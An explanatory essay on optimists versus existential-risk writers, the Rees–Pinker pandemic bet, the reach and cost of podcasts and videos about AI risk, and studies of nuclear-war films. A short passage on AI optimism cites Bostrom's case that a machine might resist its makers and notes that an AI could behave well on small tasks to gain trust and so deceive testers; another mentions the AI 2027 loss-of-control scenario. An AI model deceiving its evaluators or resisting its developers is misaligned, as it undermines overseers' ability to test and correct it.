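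Matt Ridley, a British science writer, extended the argument to human progress in general in *The Rational Optimist* (2010). An interviewer for the Hoover Institution quoted his claim that for the average person "the world is as good a place to live as it has ever been". Ridley credits trade, because people who specialise and exchange goods also exchange ideas, which combine in a "collective brain" that can solve problems no individual understands. According to Jones's *Chemistry World* review, *The rational optimist*, Ridley thinks this is how people overcame the catastrophes once predicted from nuclear war, overpopulation and pesticides. He calls the prophets of doom "apocaholics", though he told Five Books, in *The best books on Technology and Optimism*, that he had been a pessimist when young. *Continual Prosperity*, in strategy+business, found his basic thesis sensible but his case "almost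 Panglossian".

Jones remarked that Ridley, a former chairman of the bank Northern Rock, should be wary of disasters. The bank grew quickly for years by borrowing in short-term markets, and that growth gave savers no warning of trouble. When those markets froze in 2007, customers queued in the street to withdraw their savings, and the government nationalised the bank a few months later.

In *Ridley*, an article in the Dutch university magazine Resource, Ridley grants "a possibility of catastrophe" from climate change but expects less harm, partly because he thinks droughts and storms have not increased. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, concluded in 2021 that warming had already intensified heavy rain over most land and worsened drought in some regions. In a later interview, the Hoover Institution's *Lord Matt Ridley Gives Us Reasons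 to Be Cheerful*, Ridley was still hugely optimistic about what people could achieve by 2050, but described a "growing pessimism" about how much of this other people would prevent.

### Pinker's chapter on existential threats

Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* (2018) includes a chapter that replies to writers on existential risk. In an essay adapted from the book, Pinker says that nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the disasters, so a probability of one in 100 or one in 10,000 only reflects how confident somebody feels. He thinks these estimates run too high because people judge a disaster likely when they can easily picture it, and because commentators look serious when they predict doom and naive when they don't.

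Toby Ord would accept part of Pinker's objection, since he told readers that his table contained considered judgements. But a number that rests on confidence can also be too low, so the objection gives a reason to trust Ord's figures less without showing whether they should be higher or lower.

Pinker also thinks false alarms are dangerous. Fear of a "missile gap" that did not exist drove the American nuclear build-up of the 1960s, and fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons was used to justify the 2003 invasion. He adds that people can worry about only so much, and that a long list of exotic dangers may distract them from climate change and nuclear war, which he considers real and unsolved. His historical examples show that governments can exploit fear of an enemy, but they are weaker evidence against warnings about a shared danger, which seldom give a government reason to attack another country.

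Pinker rejects the claim that technology has made this a uniquely dangerous time. He calls the present "uniquely safe" because we can find an asteroid and push it off course, which our ancestors could not do. That holds for natural dangers, but by Ord's estimates they make up less than a thousandth of the total risk. Pinker's main disagreement with Ord is about engineered diseases and AI.

Pinker cites as reasons for hope an 85 per cent fall in the world's nuclear stockpiles and a 44 per cent fall in the carbon dioxide emitted per dollar of economic output. But the climate responds to total emissions, which would still rise by 12 per cent if the economy doubled while emissions per dollar fell by 44 per cent.

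Émile Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, examined the chapter in *A Detailed Critique of One Section* and accused Pinker of cherry-picking data, misquoting sources and ignoring contrary evidence. Pinker's treatment of Rees gives the charge some support. His essay presents particle colliders as a typical item on Rees's list of horrors but omits that Rees put the chance of a collider accident at one in a billion at most. In January 2019 Torres repeated the accusations in *Salon* and urged readers to search the book for hidden errors. The biologist Jerry Coyne published Pinker's answer on his blog as *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon’s hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). Two weeks earlier Pinker had replied to his other critics in Quillette's *Enlightenment Wars* (2019), complaining that they blamed the Enlightenment for everything from racism to suicide.

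### Shellenberger and Ritchie on the environment

Michael Shellenberger, an American campaigner for nuclear power, objected mainly to alarm about the environment in *Apocalypse Never* (2020). *Forbes* published his summary of the book but took it down a day later for breaking its rule against self-promotion. Quillette and other outlets republished it as *On Behalf Of Environmentalists, I Apologize For The Climate Scare* (2020). Shellenberger accepts that climate change is happening but denies that it is the end of the world or even the most serious environmental problem. He argues that modern farms spare wild land by growing more food on fewer acres, and that countries cut pollution as they move from wood to coal, oil, gas and finally uranium. He cites polls in which half the people surveyed around the world thought climate change would make humanity extinct, and one in five British children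 reported nightmares about it.

Snopes' *Shellenberger’s Optimistic, Viral Take on Climate Future Challenged by Scientists He Cites* (2020) reports interviews with several scientists whose work Shellenberger relied on. He had used a 2011 paper to deny that humans are causing a sixth mass extinction, but the paper says that one "might already be upon us or imminent". He also listed a 25 per cent fall in the area burned by fires since 2003 among facts that he said would sound like climate denial. The fall came mainly from changes in farming, and when a reporter pressed him, he conceded that readers could take the figure as a comment on climate change. He was right that the Amazon does not supply 20 per cent of the world's oxygen, but ecologists' concern is that the forest could dry into savanna and release its carbon.

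These errors damage his reliability more than his headline, since Ord also thinks climate change will probably not end humanity.

Hannah Ritchie, a data scientist at the website Our World in Data, makes a more careful case in *Not the End of the World* (2024). The Irish Times (2024) lists the seven problems she covers: air pollution, climate change, deforestation, food production, biodiversity loss, ocean plastics and overfishing. She traces each from its origins to the present and proposes remedies, but rejects shrinking the population or giving up economic growth. As a student she read every doomsday headline about the climate. She told The Bookseller, in *Hannah Ritchie on building a sustainable world*, that as she grew more distressed, she wrongly assumed that suffering in the world was growing too. The Swedish physician Hans Rosling, author of *Factfulness*, changed her mind by showing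 her long-run data on poverty and child mortality.

Ritchie accepts that climate change is a serious danger. She points out that emissions per person have peaked, and wants governments and companies to take this chance to cut total emissions. Svoboda, in *A data scientist's case for 'cautious optimism' about climate change*, found her positive tone therapeutic, but a reviewer for the Indian magazine Shaastra thought her first book unpersuasive so soon after the hottest year on record. Her second book, *Clearing the Air* (2025), answers 50 common questions about climate solutions, beginning with whether it is already too late. She is the strongest of the environmental optimists because her hope depends on people acting.

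### What a good record can show

Pinker says that doomsday predictions have all proved false. But nobody would have survived a correct prediction of human extinction, so any that we can look back on must have been false. Predictions of smaller disasters are a fairer test, and their record is mixed. The worldwide famines Ehrlich predicted did not happen, but the specialists who warned for decades of a pandemic were right.

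Some predictions fail because people act on them. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, so a forecaster who had predicted its destruction would now seem to have been wrong. Pinker considers whether this happened with the Y2K bug, a date fault that people feared would crash computers at the start of 2000. The world spent about $100 billion on repairs, but many countries and small firms that had made no preparations had no trouble either. Comparing those who acted with those who didn't is the right way to check whether acting made a difference, but nobody can make that comparison for ozone because all countries share one ozone layer.

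Improving trends are weak evidence about how likely rare disasters are. Suppose incomes grow by 2 per cent a year, but each year there is also a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that halves them. After 50 years, about 60 per cent of such worlds would have had no disaster, and their income graphs would look exactly like those of a world with no such danger.

The same problem affects the most reassuring fact about the nuclear age, that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the chance of nuclear war is the same every year, the probability of 81 quiet years is one minus that chance, multiplied by itself 81 times. An annual chance of about 3.6 per cent makes the result 5 per cent, so the record rules out anything higher at the usual 95 per cent confidence. (A common shortcut, dividing three by the number of years, gives 3.7 per cent.)

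| Annual chance of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 97% |

The top two rows describe very different futures, but the past 81 years would not be surprising under either. The 3.6 per cent is an upper limit, not a best estimate. Someone who began by thinking every possible annual chance equally likely would now put the chance of war next year at one in 83, or 1.2 per cent. In Econlib's *I Win a Bet That I Had Forgotten* (2024), a blogger wrote that his optimism "was justified" after a decade without a nuclear exchange, but that shorter record is compatible with an annual chance as high as 26 per cent.

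Most nuclear wars would leave survivors to record them, but nobody could observe a past human extinction. If 1,000 planets like the Earth each had a one-in-ten chance of losing their inhabitants every century, about 350 would still have people after ten centuries, and the historians on every one of them would find no past extinction. Some philosophers answer that survival is still evidence of safety, because any given planet is more likely to survive if it is safe. This reply leads back to the dispute over John Leslie's doomsday argument. The difficulty also affects Ord's inference from humanity's long survival, but not his evidence from the fossils of other species, whose extinctions people can observe.

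A trend is better evidence when it measures the cause of the danger. Fewer warheads would make a nuclear war less destructive, and a survey that finds the large asteroids near Earth shows directly that none is about to hit us. Rising life expectancy is almost no evidence about the danger from nuclear war or asteroids.

### Does alarm make people give up?

Pinker's greatest fear is that people who expect doom will stop trying to prevent it. His main evidence is a 2013 survey in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the outlook is grim and that people should therefore concentrate on themselves and their loved ones.

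The same survey, by Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley, also contains evidence against him. Almost 80 per cent of all respondents agreed that people must transform their worldview and way of life to create a better future, and about half agreed with the grim statement, so at least a quarter must have agreed with both. Looking after one's family is therefore compatible with wanting to change the world. A single survey is also open to a selection effect, since gloomy people may seek out gloomy messages.

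Randomised experiments are better evidence, though most concern health or the climate, not extinction. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined the results of 127 papers on frightening messages, such as warnings about smoking. On average the messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour as intended, and they worked better when they also told people what they could do. The researchers found no circumstances in which the messages backfired.

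A later experiment in 63 countries supports Pinker a little more. Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues (2024) tested eleven ways of presenting climate change on more than 59,000 people. A gloomy message made participants more willing to share information on social media, by about 12 percentage points, but less willing to do a tedious task that funded tree planting. Alarm seems to encourage easy actions more than effortful ones. No one has run such a trial on a whole book about existential risk. The effect might differ, since a reader who spends ten hours with *The Precipice* has far more time to learn what can be done.

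Writers on existential risk also deny that they preach despair. In *A Detailed Critique of One Section*, Torres pointed out that the enormous value of a possible future is a reason for hope, and endorsed the economist Paul Romer's "conditional optimism", the view that things can go well if people make the effort. Ritchie says much the same, and Ord ends his book with humanity settling the galaxy. Pinker's complaint better fits a campaign whose title says everyone will die.

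### The Rees–Pinker bet

Rees and Pinker once bet on their disagreement. *Sir Martin Rees and His Thousand-Dollar Bet* (Hennessy's View) quotes Rees's account of how the bet began. *Wired* magazine invited predictions in 2002, and he staked $1,000 that an instance of bioerror or bioterror would have killed a million people by 2020. The final terms, on the Long Bets website, required a million casualties from a single event, within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. Casualties could include people who needed hospital treatment, under a site rule quoted in Ostertag (2020).

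Pinker accepted Rees's bet in 2017. The stake was now $400, with the winnings going to charity. He argued that if an extreme kind of event has never happened, the odds are against it, and that few people want senseless destruction and fewer still could engineer a superbug. He counted two successful bioterror attacks. A cult in Oregon made 751 people ill without killing anyone, and the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five. Rees, who hoped to lose, replied that in biotechnology, as in finance, a sudden loss can wipe out years of gradual gains.

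COVID-19 then killed far more than a million people within the period. The bet excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on where the virus came from. Pinker would not have accepted the bet without that exclusion. He and Rees discussed the result by email in the first week of 2021. Most experts thought the virus had passed from animals to people, which would have made Pinker the winner, but neither man felt he could dismiss a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, so they put off the decision. Pinker and Rees (2021) warned in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* that the bet might never be settled.

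In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed on how to settle their bet. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of eleven named public health agencies said that the Covid virus had more likely than not come from a laboratory. They borrowed this criterion from the forecasting site Metaculus, as Pinker explained in a letter to the *Spectator*, *The inside story of my Covid bio bet* (2024). Fewer than two agencies did, and Pinker won on the agreed terms. The Metaculus question, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), resolved as "No".

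Just before the deadline, Ridley (2024) argued in the *Spectator* that Pinker was about to win the bet when Rees should. He found that most of the eleven agencies had expressed no view and that one, Public Health England, no longer existed. His complaint about the test is fair, because if the agencies stay silent, Pinker wins whether or not the virus escaped from a laboratory. Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of a Rees victory at only 1 per cent. Ridley's confidence about the origin is harder to justify. A separate Metaculus question, *By 2025, will a majority of US Intelligence Community organizations support* (2021), shows that by the deadline most American intelligence agencies did not favour a leak. The CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely in January 2025, but with low confidence.

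By then both men had moved towards Rees's side. Rees told Ridley that the odds had tilted in favour of a laboratory origin. Pinker put the probability of a leak, the kind of accident he had bet against, at 0.6, but he expected to collect the money.

### Optimism about AI

Pinker compares the fear of AI to the Y2K panic. He argues that a designed intelligence, unlike an evolved one, need not want to dominate. He also finds it absurd that people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine would give it control without testing it, or that such a brilliant machine would misunderstand its instructions. Nick Bostrom, however, argues that a machine could have reason to resist its makers even if it had no wish to dominate and understood them perfectly.

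The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a stronger case than Pinker in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), because they explain who would test AI and why there would be time to do it. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform society because factories had to be rebuilt around it. Hospitals, banks and courts adopt new systems slowly and demand more evidence for more dangerous uses. A machine that took every order literally would therefore fail at small tasks long before anyone trusted it with large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim to rule out a catastrophe. They recommend making society resilient to accidents and misuse, and oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because that would concentrate power and create a single point of failure.

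Their argument depends on slow adoption, but a company that uses its own AI for research does not have to wait for hospitals or courts to adopt it. A system that behaved well on small tasks to gain trust would also pass the tests they describe. They regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can study and correct, whereas Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect developers to have no chance to correct the first serious failure.

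## How did podcasts and documentaries spread the ideas?

Newspapers rarely have the space to explain the dispute over whether developers could correct a dangerous AI in time. A critic with 1,000 words can report Toby Ord's one-in-six estimate and say whether she believes it, but a podcast host with three hours can also ask where each part of the estimate comes from and object to the answer.

### Three hours with Toby Ord

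The 80,000 Hours interview with Ord came out on 7 March 2020, two days after the British edition of *The Precipice*. It lasts three hours and 14 minutes, and the charity published a full transcript.

Ord had argued that humanity's survival for 2,000 centuries shows that natural risks are low. Arden Koehler, one of the hosts, asked whether the same record should reassure us about the collapse of civilisation. Ord said it could not, because people have had cities and writing for only about 50 centuries and industry for only a couple. By the same reasoning, those shorter records rule out only a risk above roughly 2 per cent a century for societies with cities and 50 per cent for industrial ones. Koehler then asked whether the risk of extinction would fall back to the low natural rate if a collapse sent everyone back to the way people lived 15,000 years ago. Ord thought this was roughly right,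 unless the collapse had left the planet much hotter, and said the main question would be whether the survivors rebuilt civilisation before they died out. Koehler got an answer to the question she meant by asking a follow-up, which a reviewer cannot do.

Ord also told Wiblin and colleagues that he would not consider an estimate of 2 per cent for the risk from AI very different from his own 10 per cent, and that both figures would justify much the same actions. But using 2 per cent for AI would lower his combined estimate for human-made risks from one in six to about one in ten (10.5 per cent).

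He then described how a dangerous machine might get built even if most experts were wary of it. If a reasonable estimate of the chance of disaster were 20 per cent, some people would put it at 50 per cent and others at 2 per cent, and those who put it at 2 per cent would go ahead.

The interview was a much weaker test of the book. Ord was a trustee of the charity, and Robert Wiblin, the main host, said he probably wouldn't be doing his job if not for Ord. Wiblin loved the book and promised to give it to people who asked about his work. He ended by telling listeners that buying it in the first week would help it onto the bestseller list.

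William MacAskill, who was not there, was the nearest thing to an opponent. Wiblin reported his view that existential risk this century is below 1 per cent. MacAskill had reasoned that if humanity might last a million centuries, the chance that ours is the most important is about one in a million before we look at any evidence, and that the evidence is too vague to raise it much. Ord replied that the disagreement depends mostly on the starting probability, which data cannot correct here as they do in most sciences. He added that MacAskill had since moderated his position. A climate scientist, or a biologist who doubted the one-in-30 estimate for engineered pandemics, could have asked harder questions.

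The hosts spent 29 minutes on asteroids, volcanoes, exploding stars and natural risk in general, which Ord puts at one in 10,000. They spent only ten minutes on AI, which he puts at one in ten, because the podcast had already covered it in other episodes. Regular listeners missed little, but newcomers who came because of COVID-19 heard a long discussion of dangers that Ord thinks are very small.

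Many people who started the Ord interview probably didn't hear all of it. *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025) attempts to compare the cost of AI videos. A video-maker who commented on it said that YouTube viewers watch on average about 12 per cent of his most popular podcasts. Twelve per cent of the Ord interview is 23 minutes, which would take a viewer almost to the end of the part on asteroids. People who listen while driving or cooking may hear more.

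### The larger programmes

The 80,000 Hours podcast began in 2017 and by 2025 had about 127,000 subscribers on Spotify, YouTube and Apple Podcasts, by the charity's count. The figure counts people twice if they subscribe on two services, and it includes people who no longer listen.

General interviewers reached many more people, though usually with less preparation. Nick Bostrom appeared on Joe Rogan's programme in September 2019. Rogan claimed 190 million downloads a month that year, or nearly ten million per episode at about 20 episodes a month, though downloads include episodes that nobody plays. Much of the later part of the interview was about Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation, and Rogan kept asking why we could not be a civilisation that has not yet built any simulations. His audience therefore learned less about existential risk than the episode's length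 suggests.

Sam Harris, a writer with a background in neuroscience, repeatedly discussed existential risk on his podcast *Making Sense*. His guests included Bostrom, Ord and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and MacAskill appeared during his podcast tour of August 2022. Lex Fridman interviewed MacAskill in 2020, on what was then called the *Artificial Intelligence Podcast*, and Yudkowsky in 2023. By 2025 Fridman had more than four million subscribers on YouTube.

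Dwarkesh Patel had a smaller audience but prepared more thoroughly. In an April 2023 interview, he spent four hours disagreeing with Yudkowsky about whether AI would kill everyone. Abramovitch and Chen could not agree on whether to count him among AI safety broadcasters. Chen wanted to include him because important people listen to him, but Abramovitch thought few of his episodes were about safety.

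Josh Clark, co-host of the popular American podcast *Stuff You Should Know*, wrote *The End of the World* (2018), a ten-part scripted series about existential risk that combined music with interviews with Bostrom, Ord and others. A scripted series can give each danger the time it needs and leave out confusing answers, but listeners hear only the parts of the interviews that the writer has chosen.

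### Online films and a cinema documentary

Kurzgesagt, a German studio that makes animated science films, had close to 20 million YouTube subscribers when it released *The Last Human* in June 2022. The film estimates how many people might live if humanity stays on Earth and how many if it spreads to other worlds. In August, the month MacAskill's book came out, the studio released a film on whether civilisation could recover from a collapse, which the book also discusses. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that had paid to promote Ord's book, gave the studio about $3 million that year. The Gates Foundation had supported the studio earlier. Kurzgesagt says its funders have no control over its scripts, but a funder can influence which subjects the public hears about by choosing which studios to support.

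Rational Animations, a smaller channel that makes cartoons about AI and the far future, relied much more on grants. It told Abramovitch and Chen that it had received and spent about $4.4 million, much of it from Open Philanthropy and some from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund.

The most successful recent videos came from 80,000 Hours. In July 2025 its new channel, *AI in Context*, released a 34-minute film about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and may lose control of the resulting systems. The team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. 80,000 Hours reported nearly two million in the first week, and the total reached 8.9 million by December. Only about 4 per cent of the traffic came from outside YouTube, so the site's recommendations and search probably brought most of the viewers, though a newsletter to 500,000 people helped at the start.

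A second film, in October, told how the chatbot Grok came to call itself "MechaHitler". It passed three million views, according to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*, which also announced a film about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Both films tell a story, with a former actor as presenter and cinema-quality lighting. Their makers think this is why people kept watching. Some critics thought the first film told the story well but did not argue for it. A viewer could finish it without learning how much the scenario depended on its writers' judgement.

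Cinema audiences were much smaller. In *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, released in March 2026, the director Daniel Roher is about to become a father and asks experts what kind of world his child will live in. Focus Features distributed the film and advertised it as the work of Oscar-winning film-makers. It took $1,271,825 over two weeks in 786 American cinemas, according to The Numbers' page of box-office records, *The AI Doc* (2026). Assuming $12 a ticket, that is about 106,000 people. Each cinema sold an average of about 23 tickets a day on the opening weekend, and takings fell by 61 per cent the following weekend.

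Total viewing time is a fairer measure than counting YouTube views against cinema tickets, since the average viewer of the *AI 2027* film watched for about ten minutes. If everyone in the cinemas stayed for all 104 minutes of *The AI Doc*, they watched 11 million minutes, compared with 84 million for the *AI 2027* film and 25 million for the one about Grok. The cinema figure excludes people who watched at home after *The AI Doc* was released on video on 14 April.

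In 2018, Elon Musk paid for the AI documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?* to stream free for a weekend.

### Where supporters first met the ideas

The best evidence of whether anybody was persuaded comes from asking committed people how they got involved, since audience figures don't measure persuasion. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to effective altruism, regularly surveys people in the movement. In 2024, 17.9 per cent of respondents had first heard of effective altruism from somebody they knew, 15.8 per cent from 80,000 Hours, and 12.7 per cent from a book, article or blog post. The corresponding figures in *EA Survey 2022* were 22.6, 13.5 and 13.1 per cent.

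In 2024, 8.3 per cent of the men and 4.4 per cent of the women surveyed said they had discovered effective altruism through a podcast. These figures are slightly low because the survey counts people who found the movement through the 80,000 Hours podcast under 80,000 Hours. Of the 136 people who answered "a podcast", about 69 named Sam Harris's *Making Sense* and 12 named Tim Ferriss's programme, the next most popular. In an earlier round of the survey, 87 per cent of those who came through Harris were men, and their median age was 28. Podcasts mattered most for people who joined between 2015 and 2022 and have brought in a smaller share since.

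In 2024, 111 respondents said they had first heard of effective altruism from a book. Of these, 33 named *Doing Good Better*, MacAskill's earlier book, and 23 named Peter Singer's *The Life You Can Save*. Both are mainly about giving to charity effectively. Neither *The Precipice* nor *What We Owe the Future* was among the most common answers. Many respondents had joined the movement before 2020, so Ord's *The Precipice* could not have introduced them.

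The survey question is about effective altruism, and someone who first heard of the movement in a conversation about malaria nets may have learned about existential risk years later, from somebody else. The survey also reaches only people who joined and stayed. It shows that about half of those who came through podcasts came through Harris, but not what fraction of his listeners took any interest, which could be small.

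The survey's sample also contains too many followers of 80,000 Hours, because 80,000 Hours is one of the channels that advertise the survey. When the researchers left out everyone 80,000 Hours had sent to the survey, the share of respondents who named it as their first source fell from 15.8 to 11.5 per cent. They can't correct the sample by weighting it, as pollsters do with national polls, because nobody knows the makeup of the whole movement.

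The charity's own users were even less typical. In the 2022 user survey by 80,000 Hours, 61 per cent of respondents rated it the strongest influence on their careers of any resource connected with effective altruism. The charity had promoted the survey in its own newsletter and podcast, and had emailed people who had already said that it helped them get a job. A less flattering, and therefore more informative, finding was that 61 per cent had already heard of effective altruism when they found 80,000 Hours, so it did not introduce most of them to the movement. A software fault spoiled the question about how people had first heard of the charity, and few answered it.

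Paid promotion brought in some of the audience. Users who chose "other" when asked how they had heard of effective altruism often mentioned YouTube videos and newsletters that 80,000 Hours had sponsored, including those of Tom Scott, Ali Abdaal and Ferriss. In 2024 Rethink Priorities examined 1,196 written answers and judged that active outreach, such as an advertisement or a talk, had introduced 31 per cent of people to the movement. Another 24 per cent had come across something its members had made, and the remaining 45 per cent had heard of it in other ways, such as from a friend or a news article.

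### What does a minute of attention cost?

Abramovitch and Chen wanted to let donors compare videos about AI as they compare charities. They multiplied a video's views by its length and by the share of it that people watch, then divided the result by the video's cost, including the value of unpaid work. They then adjusted for the importance of the audience, how clearly the video conveys its message, and how much the person doing the calculation agrees with it. On this measure, good channels produced 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar.

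Robert Miles, a British YouTuber, had made videos on AI safety for about ten years at an estimated cost of $1 million, and people had watched them for about 31.6 million minutes, or about 32 minutes per dollar. His audience was then given a weight of 12, because nearly everyone Abramovitch asked named Miles first and three people said they worked in AI safety because of him. This raised the figure to about 380 minutes per dollar before the other adjustments. Abramovitch had asked people who already cared about the subject, so they were unlikely to include viewers whom Miles had bored or failed to convince.

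The table gives minutes unadjusted for quality, and adds the two *AI in Context* films, using their makers' estimates of cost and viewing time.

| What the money pays for | Minutes watched per dollar |
|---|---|
| An advertisement on YouTube | 8 |
| An advertisement during the Super Bowl | 8 |
| Paying people the world's average wage to watch | 10 |
| Robert Miles's channel | 32 |
| The film about Grok | about 150 |
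| The *AI 2027* film | about 530 |
| The *AI 2027* film, if it had drawn 50,000 views | 3 |

The figures for advertisements exclude production costs. The last row shows how much the results depend on luck. With 50,000 views, the most its makers had expected, the film would have been worse value than an advertisement. The Grok film took about as much work and cost slightly more, but got less than a third as much viewing time.

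Most new channels never find an audience, so an average over existing channels is a poor guide to what a new one will achieve. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* cites 120 minutes per dollar as a reason to train 20 new video-makers, but Mox was recruiting for the programme.

Even the basic data are disputed. The video-maker who gave the 12 per cent figure complained that Abramovitch and Chen had credited his short videos with 18 adjusted minutes per dollar instead of 389. He thought they had undercounted his viewing time about tenfold and included weeks before his grant began in his costs. Abramovitch replied that unpaid weeks are still a cost, because the maker could have spent them on something else. He accepted that other data might contain mistakes. For example, the first version had credited the Future of Life Institute's podcast with the 17 million views of the institute's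 whole channel, when the podcast had about one million.

The value of viewers' attention is the hardest number to estimate. 80,000 Hours guesses that an hour spent watching its videos is worth between a third and one three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website, because viewers are less likely to be people it can help and may pay less attention. An hour of viewing the *AI 2027* film cost 11 cents, so the equivalent of an hour's reading cost between 33 cents and $33. The charity considers even $33 good value compared with its other programmes. Its video team says it does not know who is watching or whether anyone behaves differently afterwards.

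## Do disaster films change what audiences believe?

Researchers can learn more about a cinema audience than video-makers can learn from viewing statistics, because they can question the same people before and after the film. Psychologists and political scientists tried a similar approach with television viewers in 1983, when an American network announced the date it would broadcast a film about nuclear war.

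### *The Day After* and the American public

ABC broadcast *The Day After* on Sunday 20 November 1983. Nicholas Meyer's film follows people in and around Kansas City and Lawrence, Kansas, through a crisis over Berlin, a Soviet missile attack and the weeks of radiation sickness afterwards. EBSCO's *The Day After* puts the American audience at about 100 million. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) puts it at over 80 million, or more than a third of the population.

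Powell notes that the argument about *The Day After* began well before ABC showed it. Carl Sagan's article on nuclear winter had appeared three weeks before the broadcast. Supporters of a "freeze", an agreement by both superpowers to stop building nuclear weapons, hoped the film would win people over, and defenders of nuclear deterrence feared it would. After the film, ABC aired a live discussion in which Sagan, the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger and others disagreed about what viewers should conclude.

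Crossen and colleagues telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening of the broadcast, some before the film and some after. The gap was short, so no other news could explain a change. But polls taken around the broadcast seemed to show that it had changed few opinions, and the team called its results "unexpected".

A poll of this kind can miss a real effect. Suppose the film persuaded one viewer in 20 to support a freeze, or four million out of 80 million. If half the people polled afterwards had seen it, support in the poll would rise by only 2.5 percentage points. Two random samples of 500 people can differ by about six points by chance, so the pollsters would probably report no change.

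Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, used a more sensitive method. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, so they could compare each person's answers from before and after. They asked how much people thought about nuclear war and whether they believed their own political actions could help prevent it. They concluded that the opinion polls had given the wrong impression of the film's impact.

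The two findings are compatible, because the polls mainly measured opinions about policy. Someone may think about nuclear war every day for a week without changing their view of how many missiles their country should have. Any change the households reported may also be due to the publicity and argument in the two weeks between the questionnaires.

There were several reasons for opinions about policy not to change. One was that most Americans already expected the worst. People whom researchers asked to imagine a nuclear war typically described complete destruction and were sure they would die. *The Day After* has many survivors, and ABC told viewers in a closing caption that a real war would probably be worse. A film is unlikely to make nuclear war seem worse to people who already expect it to kill everyone they know.

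Viewers horrified by the same film can also support opposite policies. A person who wants a nuclear freeze and a person who wants more missiles to deter the Soviet Union can watch the same burning city and each feel surer of being right.

Steyaert (1985) thought the film might even discourage people from acting, because it frightened them without showing them a clear way to remove the threat. He designed a study to test this on 63 undergraduates, comparing those who watched the film with those who did not. With about 30 students in each group, he could reliably detect only a very large difference. His reasoning is still useful as a prediction to test on later films, and it agrees with experiments in which frightening health messages work better when they tell people what to do.

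### What Reagan's diary shows

Ronald Reagan watched a tape of the film at Camp David, the presidential retreat, in October 1983, before it aired. In a diary entry quoted by Mental Floss, he called it "very effective" and wrote that it left him "greatly depressed". Craig (2023) argues in *The Day After* that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy".

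Reagan's diary is good evidence of his mood, but not evidence that the film changed his views. In the same entry he wrote that he could not say whether the film would help the "anti-nukes", and that his own reaction was that America must do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to prevent a nuclear war. He already held both views, and had said in a radio address in April 1982, a year and a half before he saw the film, that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought.

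A later diary entry, written two days before the broadcast, supports Craig's argument even less. In it, Reagan called the film anti-nuclear propaganda and wrote that his administration would use it to argue for continuing its existing policy. The secretary of state, George Shultz, did so on ABC straight after the film. The West German parliament approved the deployment of new American missiles two days after the broadcast, and the first ones arrived that week.

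Reagan's tone toward the Soviet Union did change. He called for dialogue in a speech on 16 January 1984, and in 1987 he signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles. But other events might also have influenced him. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September 1983, killing 269 people. That November the Pentagon briefed him on its plans for nuclear war, which he found sobering. From 1985 he could negotiate with a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. The film may well have made the danger more vivid to him, and perhaps he was especially open to that because he had spent much of his life in Hollywood. No document shows that he would have acted differently if he had not seen it.

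According to a popular story, Reagan sent a telegram to Nicholas Meyer, the director of *The Day After*, after the 1987 INF Treaty, crediting the film with a part in the agreement. Meyer later said that there was no telegram.

In June 1983 Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into the computer that controls America's nuclear missiles and nearly starts a war. A few days later he asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether this could really happen. Vessey looked into it and told him a week later that the problem was much worse than he thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers. The journalist Fred Kaplan reconstructed these events in *Dark Territory* (2016). They are stronger evidence of influence than Reagan's diary entry on *The Day After* because they link the film to a policy through Reagan's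 question and Vessey's answer.

### *Threads*

The BBC's *Threads* (1984), written by Barry Hines and directed by Mick Jackson, is much bleaker than *The Day After*. It begins with a young couple in Sheffield expecting a baby and continues for 13 years after the nuclear attack. Smoke blocks the sun, harvests fail, and the children who grow up afterwards barely speak. According to the captions, Britain's population may fall from about 56 million before the war to between four and eleven million.

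Most disaster films end with the survivors about to rebuild, but in *Threads* they are losing the ability to do so. If the rest of the world had suffered in the same way and nobody ever recovered, this would be an existential catastrophe, and few other dramas of its time showed one so clearly. Nearly seven million people watched the first broadcast, but researchers seem to have studied them less closely than they studied American viewers, so claims that the film changed British opinion rest mainly on people's memories of it.

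### *The Day After Tomorrow* in four studies

Twentieth Century Fox released *The Day After Tomorrow* in about 80 countries at the end of May 2004. In Roland Emmerich's film, global warming melts polar ice, the fresh water shuts down an Atlantic current that warms the north, a wave floods Manhattan, and a new ice age begins within days. *Double Impact* (Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz, 2004) estimates from ticket sales that between 70 and 100 million people had seen the film by mid-September.

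Before *The Day After Tomorrow* was released, some scientists hoped it would alarm people who ignored their reports. Others feared that a film in which the northern hemisphere freezes almost overnight would make climate change look silly. At least five research teams studied its effect on audiences.

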